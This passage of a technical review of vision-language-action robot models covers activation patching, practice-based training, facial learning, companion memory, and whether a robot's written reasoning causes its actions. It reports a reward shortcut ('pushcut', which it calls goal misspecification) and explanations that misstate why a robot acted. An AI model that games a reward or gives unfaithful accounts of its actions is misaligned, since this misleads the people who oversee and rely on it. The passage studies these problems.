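Because Wulff and Cangelosi used recordings, they couldn't see whether a robot would complete its task. Jiang and colleagues had the same two kinds of model attempt whole tasks. On the Long subset, replacing the objects' names with random nouns left π0.5's success rate about the same (92.4% before, 94.2% after) and lowered GR00T's from 94.4% to 87.4%. This agrees with the weak effect of absent objects. On the Goal subset, where a scene allows several tasks, the same change lowered success rates by 16.5 and 22.3 percentage points. Nouns may therefore matter more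 to both models than the Long results suggest.

### Why a finding in one model may fail in another

Grant and colleagues made their most useful comparison between models in a smaller experiment. They replaced the instruction with the same number of filler words, so the robot had the scene but no request. They then tried to restore the request by changing activations in one layer of the vision-language part, using the average difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with filler. In one version they made a separate change at each word position, and in another they made the same change at all of them. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

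| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler, separate changes | – | 26 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler, same change everywhere | 113 of 150 | 0 of 150 | – | – | – |
| Filler, random change | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |

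This is stronger causal evidence than the insertions at layers 16 and 17, because the robot still had to use the scene to carry out the restored request. A single direction was enough in π0.5 but did not work in SmolVLA, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded. The experiment doesn't show whether the change could outweigh a competing instruction.

Changing a single direction can also alter a network's output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows. Replacing all the activations at the instruction's positions avoids much of this problem. In π0.5, it restored the task in 137 of 150 attempts.

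Some differences between models follow from how their designers connected the parts. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the image positions can't use information from the instruction, which comes after them, so the network has to compute the requested object's location at later text positions. In π0.5, image and text positions can use information from each other, and researchers using patching found location information at both. Models with similar names can also differ in structure. GR00T N1.5, which Grant and colleagues studied, has 16 layers in its action module, while GR00T N1.7 has 32 and uses a different backbone.

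For a particular checkpoint, patching can now show where the requested object enters the computation, where its location becomes available, and which connections the action expert needs. This explains part of the internal cause of an action, but not why a policy that encodes a new request so often carries out the old one. Developers also can't assume that the same results will hold after further training. Grant and colleagues compared two versions of OpenVLA that output movements in different ways, and found that their average activations were nearly identical in layers 1 to 15 and differed most in the last layer. Findings about early layers may therefore be more likely to hold after fine-tuning than findings about late ones, but only repeating the patching can confirm this, since Wulff and Cangelosi found that a small change in activations can have a large effect on movement.

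## Robots that learn from people and keep changing in use

Results from patching apply to a single checkpoint, and developers keep replacing checkpoints. A robot can also behave differently after months with the same people because its weights or stored notes have changed, or because of the current conversation. Someone who only watches the robot can't tell which of these caused the difference, so it helps to start with cases where researchers know what changed.

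### Practice with labelled attempts

Physical Intelligence trained its model *π*0.6* to improve through practice, using a method it calls RECAP. The robot attempts a task hundreds of times, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. The developers then retrain the model on recordings of these attempts and on demonstrations of the task, and can repeat the cycle.

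A failed attempt may contain many good movements, so the developers need a way to judge individual moments. They train a second network, the value function, to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Each step costs one point and a failure costs a large number of points, so a value of −100 means that the robot probably needs another 100 steps. The advantage of a stretch of movement is

advantage = points during the stretch + value after it − value before it

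Suppose the value is −100 before a stretch of 50 steps and −30 after it. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, meaning the robot is 20 steps ahead of the estimate. If the robot instead fumbles the cup and the value after the stretch is −90, the advantage is −50 − 90 + 100 = −40.

A program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the training example when the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Experts' corrections always get the positive label because the developers assume that experts correct well. The policy learns to imitate all the movements together with their labels, and the developers set the label to positive when the robot runs. π0.7's quality scores work in much the same way, but a network assigns most of the advantage labels.

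| Task | Time limit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour after two rounds, with over 90% of attempts successful |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half as many failures |
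| Assemble a cardboard box | 600 seconds | Twice as many successes per hour after two rounds |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% of attempts successful after two rounds |

The baseline is the same model after training on demonstrations of the task but before practice. Successes per hour depend on both speed and reliability, so doubling them doesn't mean the robot is twice as reliable. For example, a robot that takes 180 seconds per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time achieves 16 successes an hour. If practice cuts the time to 100 seconds and raises the success rate to 90%, it achieves about 32.

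In two of the tests, the robot improved without anyone demonstrating a correction. One used T-shirts and shorts, and the other was the collar test, in which the model often folded the shirt wrongly before it practised. People still judged the outcomes and reset the scene. The developers also trained models on the T-shirt data with two established reinforcement-learning methods, and both achieved far fewer successes per hour than RECAP, so the extra recordings can't account for the whole gain. The company ran all these tests itself.

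Box assembly shows why one round may be too few to judge by. After the first round, the robot succeeded more often than before but completed fewer boxes per hour, so it must have become slower. After the second round, it was better on both measures. Each round for this task consisted of 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an expert could step in.

The developers retrain in batches, so the weights change only between rounds. In one demonstration the robot made espresso for 13 hours and had the same weights at the end as at the start. The developers also start each round from the pretrained checkpoint instead of the previous round's model, which they found helps avoid drift. The first-round robot therefore influences the second only through the attempts it added to the collection of recordings. A developer who wants to know where a habit came from has to search those recordings,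 because no series of checkpoints leads from one round to the next.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same recipe to humanoid robots for shops, using a GR00T model, and also restarts each round from the pretrained checkpoints. It points out that the value function only labels training data and never runs on the working robot. The policy learned from these labelled recordings which movements tend to come with a positive label. So if a trained robot changes its grip on a bottle, the explanation cannot be that it estimated the value of both grips and chose the better one.

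### A push that nobody demonstrated

π*0.6's developers describe its exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot mostly repeats what it already does and tries something new only through chance variation or human corrections. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) gave a policy more freedom to explore. They let a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned from demonstrations practise in simulation, added randomness to its choice of movements, and left out a common penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point.

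The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 for anything else. The policy made eight attempts from the same starting scene, and the program scored each attempt against the group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, the program discards the group because equal rewards give it nothing to learn from.

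The method depends on demonstrations. With no demonstrations of five two-armed tasks, the policy succeeded in 0% of attempts at them, both before and after practice. With 100 demonstrations of each task, practice raised the average success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000, from 28.2% to 50.4%.

In one of these tasks, the robot has to put a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, moving it and setting it down, but after practice the policy pushed the can to the pot. It also learned to push in a task where it had to place one object to the right of another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and attribute it to the reward, which is 1 whether the robot pushes or grasps. They show pictures of the pushing but don't say how often it replaced grasping.

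The reward explains why the policy kept pushing once it had worked, but not how it started. A failed grasp may have knocked a can into the right place by chance. The policy may also have learned something about pushing from the earlier robot recordings used to train OpenVLA, even though the demonstrations of this task contained no pushing. Researchers could investigate by searching those recordings for pushes, and by saving the attempts from practice to find the first successful push.

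Pushing is a sensible shortcut with a can but could be a bad one with a full cup of coffee. A reward based only on the final position would still count the push as a success. That would be goal misspecification, because the reward would omit something the developers cared about.

Li and colleagues also tested how practice and further demonstrations affect tasks outside the training set. They trained the policy on nine LIBERO tasks at a time and tested it on a tenth. With more demonstrations, success on the tenth task often dropped to 0%. With practice, it rose in all nine tests, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%. By their description, the starting model had already trained on one demonstration of each of the ten tasks, although they call the tenth task unseen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that practice preserves and strengthens an existing ability than that it creates a new one.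 It also suggests that the forgetting in some fine-tuned VLAs depends on the training method as well as the data.

These changes to the weights took place in simulation, before anyone used the robot. On two real arms, practice in simulation raised average success on four tasks from 17.5% to 38.5%, with 50 trials per task. That is a considerable gain for a policy trained without any real recordings of those tasks, but the robot still failed in most trials.

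### A face that learned its own movements

Robots can also learn to control their faces through practice. *Robot, can you say 'Cheese'?* (Evarts, 2024) describes Emo, a silicone-covered head with 26 motors from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University. The researchers had Emo make random movements in front of a camera for a few hours, while a network learned which motor commands produce which expressions. A second network learned from videos of people to predict an expression from the first small changes in a face.

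The research paper *Human-robot facial coexpression* reports that the robot Emo can predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before the person smiles, early enough to smile at the same time. The paper says that doing so requires correctly inferring the person's emotional state, but the prediction alone doesn't show that Emo makes this inference. A network could learn how the early movements of a smile usually continue without representing whether the person is happy, polite or embarrassed.

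The laboratory's next robot learned to move its lips in time with speech. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*, again began with random movements, and recorded 20,000 pictures of the face with the motor command for each. They then used Wav2Lip, an existing program, to create artificial videos in which the robot's face appeared to speak. A network reduced every picture, real or artificial, to 16 numbers. For each artificial picture, they found the real picture with the closest numbers and used its motor command. After four rounds of this matching, another network learned to turn target pictures into smooth sequences of commands.

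The press release, Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), gives a simpler account, in which the robot learned to use its face by watching its reflection in a mirror and learned human lip movement from "hours of YouTube videos". The research paper describes a camera and the artificial videos, and doesn't mention YouTube. In the paper's account, the information about how people's lips move came mainly from Wav2Lip, a network that had already learned to match mouths to speech.

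Hu and colleagues tested the robot on three English sentences. They measured the average squared difference between the 16 numbers for the robot's face and those for the target video. They also asked 1,300 people to watch one short clip each and choose which of three robot performances best matched an artificial reference video.

| Method | Average error, by sentence | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Learned lip movement | 0.012–0.014 | 62.5% |
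| Closest match by lip outline | 0.37–0.40 | 14.4% |
| Jaw opens with loudness | 0.63–0.83 | 23.2% |
| Random movements from the recordings | 0.54–0.58 | – |

The survey is better evidence than the error measurement. The error measures how closely the robot copies a target, using the same kind of numbers that the system uses to choose its movements, so it favours the learned method. It also doesn't match the raters' preference between the two simpler methods. They preferred the moving jaw to the lip-outline method, although the moving jaw's error was about twice as large. The raters' clear preference for the learned method shows that it improves on simple alternatives, which is all Hu and colleagues claim. The survey didn't ask whether the robot looked natural.

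The errors for ten other languages stayed within the range for English. Because the error compares the robot with its artificial target, these results show that the robot can copy targets in those languages. They do not show whether a native speaker would find the lip movements convincing.

Lipson says in the press release that the robot had particular difficulty with hard sounds like "B" and with puckered lips, as in "W". The paper reports that the robot closed its lips accurately for the "b" in "blue", and that raters preferred the learned method most strongly in clips with many closed or rounded lips. Both can be true if the simpler methods did even worse on these sounds. Hu and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalises lips left open when they should close, so they specified part of this behaviour directly. The robot also falls short of the timing of people, who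 begin to shape their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound. The researchers expect training on aligned sound, video and motor data to bring it closer.

In the press release Lipson also says that "The more it interacts with humans, the better it will get". The paper reports no experiment in which the face improved through conversation. The robot's networks learned from recordings before the tests, and the paper describes no retraining during use. Hu adds that gestures will become more sensitive to context as the "context window", the amount of conversation a language model can take in at once, grows. This would give the model more of the conversation to work from, so the robot's gestures could become better timed as a conversation goes on without the robot learning anything it would keep afterwards.

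### Memory and the impression of growth

A companion robot usually remembers things about its owner by storing notes, not by changing its weights. If it asks about its owner's sister, the developer can find the note that led to the question. This explains the question much more completely than anyone can explain most of a VLA's movements.

*M2HRI* (2026), a framework for robots driven by language models, compares robot agents with and without long-term memory. The memory significantly improved how accurately the agents recalled earlier information and how well they took account of users' preferences. It improved how natural the interaction was by less, because the recent conversation was enough to keep replies coherent within a session. The agents without long-term memory seemed impersonal rather than broken. The comparison supports the claim that long-term memory makes a robot's replies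 more personal. It doesn't show that the robot develops a character, because a robot could get better at using facts about its owner while keeping the same manner.

Memory can also affect the owner. *Not Forgotten* (2026) presents a personalised memory of past encounters for a robot head called Kim, and cites psychological research on remembering and forgetting as signals of how much one person matters to another. If people interpret a robot's memory in the same way, they may talk more openly and for longer to a robot that remembers them. This gives the robot more to store and refer to, and the relationship seems to deepen on both sides, even though only a file has changed in the robot.

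Suppose a company advertises a companion with a "growing personality". Several mechanisms could produce that impression.

| What changes | What the owner might notice | After someone clears the memory |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The robot refers to a joke from ten minutes ago | The effect usually ends with the conversation anyway |
| The stored memory | It greets her by name and asks about her sister | The effect disappears |
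| The language model's weights | It has a warmer tone or new abilities | The effect remains |
| A scheduled feature | It tells new stories after 30 days | The effect remains, unless the schedule depends on the memory |
| The owner | She finds the robot easier to talk to | The effect may remain, since she still knows how to talk to it |

A robot learns in the sense that π*0.6 does only if its weights change, and even then its owner may have contributed nothing to the change. A scheduled feature involves no learning. To document a growing personality, a company would have to define a trait, such as how often the robot jokes or disagrees, measure it in the same situations over time, and show that it changes with the owner's behaviour. A recording of a robot that talks more familiarly in its sixth month shows none of this, because a longer list of notes could have the same effect.

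A stored memory can also make a robot behave worse. If the speech recogniser turns "I can't stand jazz" into "I can stand jazz", the robot may save a note of the wrong preference, which could affect every later conversation about music. The owner might think the robot is being stubborn. Deleting the note would fix the error, whereas correcting a mistaken association in the model's weights might require further training.

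### Separating the robot's change from the person's

People adapt to robots. They learn to speak in short sentences, wait for the microphone and avoid requests that usually fail. Suppose a household robot carries out 60% of spoken requests correctly in the first week and 80% in the eighth. If the researchers saved a copy of the robot each week, including its memory and prompt, they could replay recorded requests from both weeks to both copies. With invented figures, the result might be:

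| | First-week requests | Eighth-week requests |
|---|---|---|
| First-week robot | 60% | 78% |
| Eighth-week robot | 62% | 80% |

The people account for 18 of the 20 percentage points, because even the old robot does well with the new requests. Without the replay, the robot would seem to have learned from its owners. The method suits single commands better than conversation, where what a person says depends on the robot's previous reply. For conversation, researchers could give some households a robot whose memory and software stay fixed and compare them with households whose robots can change. If both groups report the same improvement in conversations after two months, the robot's changes are probably not the main reason.

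Facial expressions raise the same problem within a second. If Emo smiles when it predicts a person will smile, the person may be smiling back. Lipson says he can't help smiling at a robot that smiles at him. To separate prediction from influence, researchers would have to hide the robot's face or keep it still in some trials, and check whether the person still smiles when the network predicts a smile.

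Software updates are harder for outsiders to detect. Many social robots use a language model that runs on a company's servers, so the company can replace the model without any visible change to the robot. Researchers or owners can watch for this by asking the robot the same questions every day with its memory empty. They would ask each question several times, because the same model can give different answers. If the answers shift on the same day in many households, an update is the likely cause. If they stay the same while ordinary conversations change, the cause is more likely to be the robot's stored notes or the people talking to it. Updates are harder to detect this way if the company releases them to a few households at a time.

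Researchers have begun to study robots driven by language models over repeated sessions, which can show gradual change that a single meeting can't. *Not Forgotten* cites one such study with university students. Researchers can explain a change between sessions only if they record the model's version, the prompt and the memory each time, as well as what people said and did. If they collect only conversations and questionnaires, a rise in how much participants like the robot could be due to its memory, an update, growing familiarity or dissatisfied participants dropping out.

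An update may include what a company learned from its users. If a company trains its next model on conversations from thousands of homes, the robot in any one home will change almost entirely because of other people's conversations. It would be reasonable to tell its owner that the robot learns from people, but she would be wrong to conclude that its new jokes came from her.

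## Whether a robot's own explanation matches the cause of its action

When people ask a talking robot why it did something, it usually gives a sensible answer. Suppose an arm fetches the butter and the robot says, "I saw the butter and picked it up." If the arm only went to where the butter is usually kept, the answer is wrong about the cause, although nothing the person saw contradicts it. The reliability of such an answer depends on how the robot's text is connected to its movement.

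In the simplest arrangement, a separate language model writes the explanation afterwards from the conversation, the camera images and the robot's log. It can report logged facts, such as that the speech recogniser transcribed a word as "bye", but it has no access to the motor policy, so its account of why the arm moved is a guess. Some social robots use the same language model to choose a gesture and to explain it later. Even then, the model generates the explanation afresh from the transcript, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for accurately describing how it chose the gesture.

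### Plans that the action module reads

π0.5 writes a subtask in words and then computes a movement with that subtask as part of its input. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also writes text before it moves. In this arrangement the text is one real cause of the action, which is why a person could coach π0.7 through a new job by supplying the subtasks. It isn't the only cause, though. "Pick up the spice bottle" doesn't settle which bottle the robot takes or how it grips it.

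A robot's movements can also fail to carry out a correct plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (*Do What You Say*, 2025) fine-tuned the robot policy π0 to write down its plan, what it had done and what it had to do next. On familiar LIBERO tasks the written plans were always correct, so most failures came from the movements. In one example the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. To reduce such errors, the researchers had the policy propose several movement sequences, simulated each one, and used a vision-language model to choose the one whose outcome best fitted the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks.

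Wu and colleagues call a plan faithful if the movements achieve what it describes. By that standard, a plan to fetch the soup is faithful if the robot fetches it, even if the plan didn't cause the movements. The plan is unfaithful if it causes the robot to reach for the soup but the robot drops it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use a definition closer to the question of cause. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action, so reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

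### Reasoning that helps even when the robot stops writing it

Embodied chain-of-thought is a method for training a VLA to write out its reasoning before each movement. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), using a version of OpenVLA. The model wrote a plan, the current subtask, a direction such as "move left", and the positions of the gripper and the objects in the picture. On a real arm, its success rate was 66% with a familiar camera view and 64% with a new one, compared with 44% and 30% for a model trained on the same robot recordings without the reasoning.

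For the training data, a program worked out each direction, such as "move left", from the robot's recorded movement, and Google's Gemini then wrote a plan and brief reasons to fit. The policy therefore learned to produce explanations that another model had composed after the fact, not the reasoning of the people who had operated the robot. Because the directions came from the movements, the text and the action would tend to agree even if the policy computed them separately.

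Zawalski and colleagues report that the robot's written reasoning often correlated strongly with its actions, but warn that the model could write one plan and follow another. Their best evidence that the text affects the actions comes from correcting it. On the hardest tasks, the robot succeeded in 32% of attempts without correction. When a person could interrupt once, with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner", and ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to match, success rose to 80%. The corrected text evidently changed what the robot did, but this doesn't show how much the robot's own text determines its actions when nobody corrects it.

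In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested three possible explanations for why the method helps, training a different version of the policy for each. Learning to write the reasoning might improve the network's internal representations or give it easier steps to learn first, or the extra text might simply allow more computation.

| Training | Reasoning written in use | Success, simulation | Success, real arm |
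|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning before every action | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Same, but with reasoning left out of some examples | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning first, actions in a later stage | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning supplied as input only | No | 70.3% | – |
| Reasoning and actions as separate exercises | No | 69.3% | – |
| Meaningless filler before every action | Filler only | 63.4–63.9% | – |

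Filler made the policy worse, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain, at least in the small model tested. The results best support the idea that learning to reason improves the representations.

When the policy stopped writing out its reasoning, it kept 9.0 of the 9.2 percentage points it had gained in simulation, but only 9.9 of 27.0 on the real arm. Each real-arm figure comes from 111 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Without written reasoning, the policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle on the real arm. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the policy to memorise the reasoning.

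Generating the text slowed the policy from three or four decisions a second to about one, so developers have a reason to leave it out. If they generate it only when someone asks for an explanation, the text comes from a different computation than the one that moved the arm. It may still describe the scene and the task correctly, but it can't have caused the earlier movement.

### Changing the text and watching the arm

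An edit test changes the written reasoning and keeps everything else the same. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes new reasoning before every ten movements. For the task "turn on the stove", the policy's reasoning ended with "Turn the knob on the stove." A tester could replace "stove" with "cream cheese box" throughout the reasoning and leave the instruction unchanged.

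| What the arm does | What this shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cream cheese | The object named in the text influenced the choice | Whether the text matters in other scenes |
| Turns on the stove as usual | The policy didn't need correct text here | Whether it would use the text if the instruction were unclear |
| Hesitates or fumbles | The text affects the movement | Whether its meaning matters, or any odd text would do the same |

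The tester also needs two controls. The first runs the original reasoning through the editing software unchanged, to show whether the software itself disturbs the policy. The second replaces the reasoning with gibberish. This helps interpret the last row, because a policy that uses the meaning of the reasoning should react differently to gibberish than to a plan for another object.

Trinh and colleagues swapped object names in this way in the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal subset. They also altered the instruction, and in one condition they paired the altered instruction with the reasoning that the policy had generated for the original one. This pairing is similar to activation patching, except that it transfers sentences instead of activations. Each condition had 600 runs.

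| Instruction | Reasoning | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names another object | 76.5% |
| Names another object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names another object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning made many runs succeed despite a wrong instruction, and success rose on all ten tasks, so the reasoning text is a cause of what this policy does. But when only the reasoning was wrong, the robot still did the original task in about three quarters of runs. Anyone using the text to predict the robot's actions in those runs would have been misled.

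The researchers had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. They scored only the original task, so the failures don't show whether the arm reached for the object named in the edited text. In five recordings they inspected, the robot succeeded three times and acted on the wrongly named object twice.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the same model in LIBERO-Plus and found that changing or removing its reasoning had almost no effect on success. Over 100 episodes per condition, the robot succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 87% when the reasoning named the wrong object, 91% when it gave the opposite action, 90% when it was gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. None of the differences was statistically significant. The edits changed the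 gripper's commands, but gibberish changed them about as often as the opposite action did.

They also compared stated intentions to grasp or release with what the gripper did next. It moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. The 9.0% probably understates how well the text matches the action, because an arm still approaching a cup does not need to close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

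Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the tasks. Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped object names on all four LIBERO subsets. Success fell by 19.3 points on Goal but only 3.2 to 6.2 on the others, an average of 8.4 across all four. For the same kind of edit, Karnik's data are compatible with a drop of up to 5 points. If Karnik's episodes were spread evenly over the subsets, the choice of tasks would explain most but not quite all of the difference. Karnik and colleagues also always left the instruction correct, so the policy could succeed without using the written reasoning. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its written reasoning most when the scene allows several tasks and the instruction doesn't specify which one to do.

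Other policies may rely much more on their reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a different test. It interrupts the reasoning after each step, forces the policy to act, and measures how far that action is from the one the policy takes after the full text. A large difference is treated as a sign that the reasoning is faithful. The difference was small when the policy had written no reasoning, which suggests that the action depended little on the text. Larger differences partway through are hard to interpret, because a half-finished text, like an empty instruction, may disrupt the policy simply because it is unusual.

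### Cars, and changing the cause instead

Karnik and colleagues also tested a driving model, which outputs a path for a car. They used a second network to steer the written reasoning of Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 towards statements that fitted the scene, without changing the driving model's weights. In 300 difficult simulated clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32. The effect on braking is less clear. Statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. If those totals cover all the statements, the car with steered reasoning slowed by only about 0.004 metres per second on average after each statement.

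*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that the same model's reasoning had no measurable influence on its path. The model produced nearly identical paths in the same scene whether the text called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The two results may differ because Karnik's corrections agreed with the camera images, while most of these texts must have contradicted them. A model that gives more weight to the images than to the text could respond to the corrections and ignore the contradictory texts.

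Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, instead removed the reasoning from their driving models' training and found only minor changes in planning. Removing information about the car's own motion and route harmed planning much more. However, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that such a comparison can't show whether one trained model's path depends on the reasoning it writes.

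The same study also proposes testing the link between explanation and action by removing an object from the camera image. Suppose a car changes lanes and its text gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the tester removes the tree and the car still changes lanes, the tree wasn't needed for the manoeuvre. If the car stays in its lane but the text still mentions a tree, the text doesn't track the cause. If both change, the explanation passes the test, but the text may still have played no part in the steering, because each could depend on the image separately.

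Foutter and colleagues tested driving models with edited images of this kind. They had trained one model with a reward for reasoning that was consistent with the scene, with its own earlier steps and with the car's path. That model responded to the edits 1.6 times as well as a leading model. They acknowledge that consistent reasoning is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. In a separate check of 200 driving samples, they found that reinforcement learning often improved a model's path even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

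### Trust and accurate prediction

An explanation could make people trust a robot without helping them predict what it will do. User studies give mixed evidence on whether explanations increase trust. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants tended to rate an assistive robot as more dependable when its explanations were more detailed (p = 0.047), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.134). *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations did not significantly change trust in a software planner. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people who could compare language models' answers placed more trust in answers with explanations, especially explanations written after the answer, and less in answers with false explanations.

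People may find false explanations harder to notice in a robot. A robot that says "The butter is on the left, so I reached left" can be right about where the butter is and which way its arm moved, but wrong that the butter's position caused the movement.

There is less evidence on understanding. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites one study in which robots' explanations could fail to improve users' understanding or decisions, and another in which explanations at several levels helped. None of these results compares the gain in trust with the gain in accurate prediction. Researchers could make that comparison by showing people several of a robot's actions, with or without its explanations, then moving the butter and asking where the arm will go. Explanations that raised trust without improving these predictions would have made the robot more persuasive.

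## What developers report, predict and disclose

A robot's developers can say far more about its behaviour than the robot can. They have its training data, its saved checkpoints and the failed attempts left out of published videos. But they choose which results to publish, and outsiders seldom repeat their tests. A reader can treat their statements like medical case reports, in which one well-described case shows that something can happen, but not how often or why.

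*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but not the mechanisms a network learns. So when a robot does something new, its developers have to investigate their own system, as Physical Intelligence did after π0.7 used an air fryer.

### A sweet potato in the air fryer

The company had recorded no demonstrations of loading food into an air fryer. On its website, Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", did part of the job after a few false starts but didn't finish. In the research paper, they say more bluntly that simply asking for such a task "would not work", because it has several stages and can take up to five minutes.

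The robot did much better when a person talked it through the job with steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Coaching also helped it empty the air fryer and toast a bagel, whereas the company's earlier models did very poorly even with coaching. After the developers trained the subtask component on coaching sessions for five tasks, the robot did roughly as well alone as it had with the coach.

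The coach supplied the order of the steps and decided when to move on to the next one, so the coached runs show that π0.7 can apply short instructions to an unfamiliar appliance, but not that it could work out how to use one. According to the French technology site Clubic, Ashwin Balakrishna, one of the researchers, said that the team gradually adjusted the wording of its instructions, and that the robot's success rate rose without any change to the model or its data. A success rate obtained this way partly reflects how long someone spent looking for good instructions.

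The developers also wanted to know where the robot had learned what an air fryer is. After a long search, they found two of their own recordings, made in a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer, as well as recordings in the public dataset DROID. They say these episodes look quite different from what π0.7 did, and take this as a sign that it combined skills from several sources.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes the DROID clip in more detail. A robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Together, the clips the company found cover opening, filling and closing an air fryer. π0.7 still had to adapt these steps to a different robot, a different kitchen and a sweet potato, but that is a smaller step than inventing the procedure.

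A long search can miss a skill that appears under another label or in the middle of another task, so an experiment would be more informative. The company has already trained versions of π0.7 with a fifth of the data removed, so it could train one without the air-fryer clips and coach both that version and the full model through the task. If they did equally well, the clips would not explain the full model's performance.

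Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test. Clubic notes that no common method exists for checking such results independently, because each team uses its own conditions and criteria for success.

### A banana for a brush

A second case comes from Generalist AI, which trains its robot models "from the ground up on physical experience". In August 2026, its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that the company had been training for over eight months on recordings of physical activity in homes, warehouses and factories. The developers fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. They then gave the robot other objects in place of the brush.

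When the robot had a banana, it used it to sweep the block into the bowl. When it had a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company says that its fine-tuning data contained no examples of a dustpan being used this way and that, to the best of its knowledge, its earlier training data contained none either.

The dustpan is more interesting than the banana, because scooping and tipping are different movements from those in the brush demonstrations and can't come from copying them. A policy would use a banana without recognising it as a substitute for a brush if it had learned to grasp whatever long object lies near the block and sweep with it. Offering the robot a banana and a piece of string together would help to test this.

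The developers looked for related training examples by comparing descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes, many more than anyone could check by eye. The search could miss actions that the descriptions left out, such as someone tipping crumbs out of a dustpan in a scene labelled "tidy the workshop".

Generalist AI reports success rates for other tests. Across ten short tasks, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. With ten steps of training on five minutes of data per task, the average was 83%. But the announcement doesn't say how many times the robot tried the banana or the dustpan, so a reader can't tell whether it does these things regularly or did them by chance.

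The company says it is "difficult to pinpoint" why the model can learn from one demonstration. It suggests that physical work is full of repeated cycles, and that the model may have learned to detect and continue them. Developers could test this by training smaller models on the same recordings with most of the repetition removed and checking whether the ability still appears.

It also reports that ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and infers that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. This inference is plausible, but the size of a change in the weights doesn't show how much new behaviour it produces. Small changes inside a VLA can have large effects on movement, as they did in the patching experiments.

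The same flexibility can also be unwelcome. Some models that Generalist AI had fine-tuned only to put one block into one bowl went on to sort blocks by colour. The company presents this as a tendency to organise, but an owner who had arranged the blocks on purpose might see it as disobedience. She could not have predicted it from the fine-tuning data.

### Fifty household tasks in simulation

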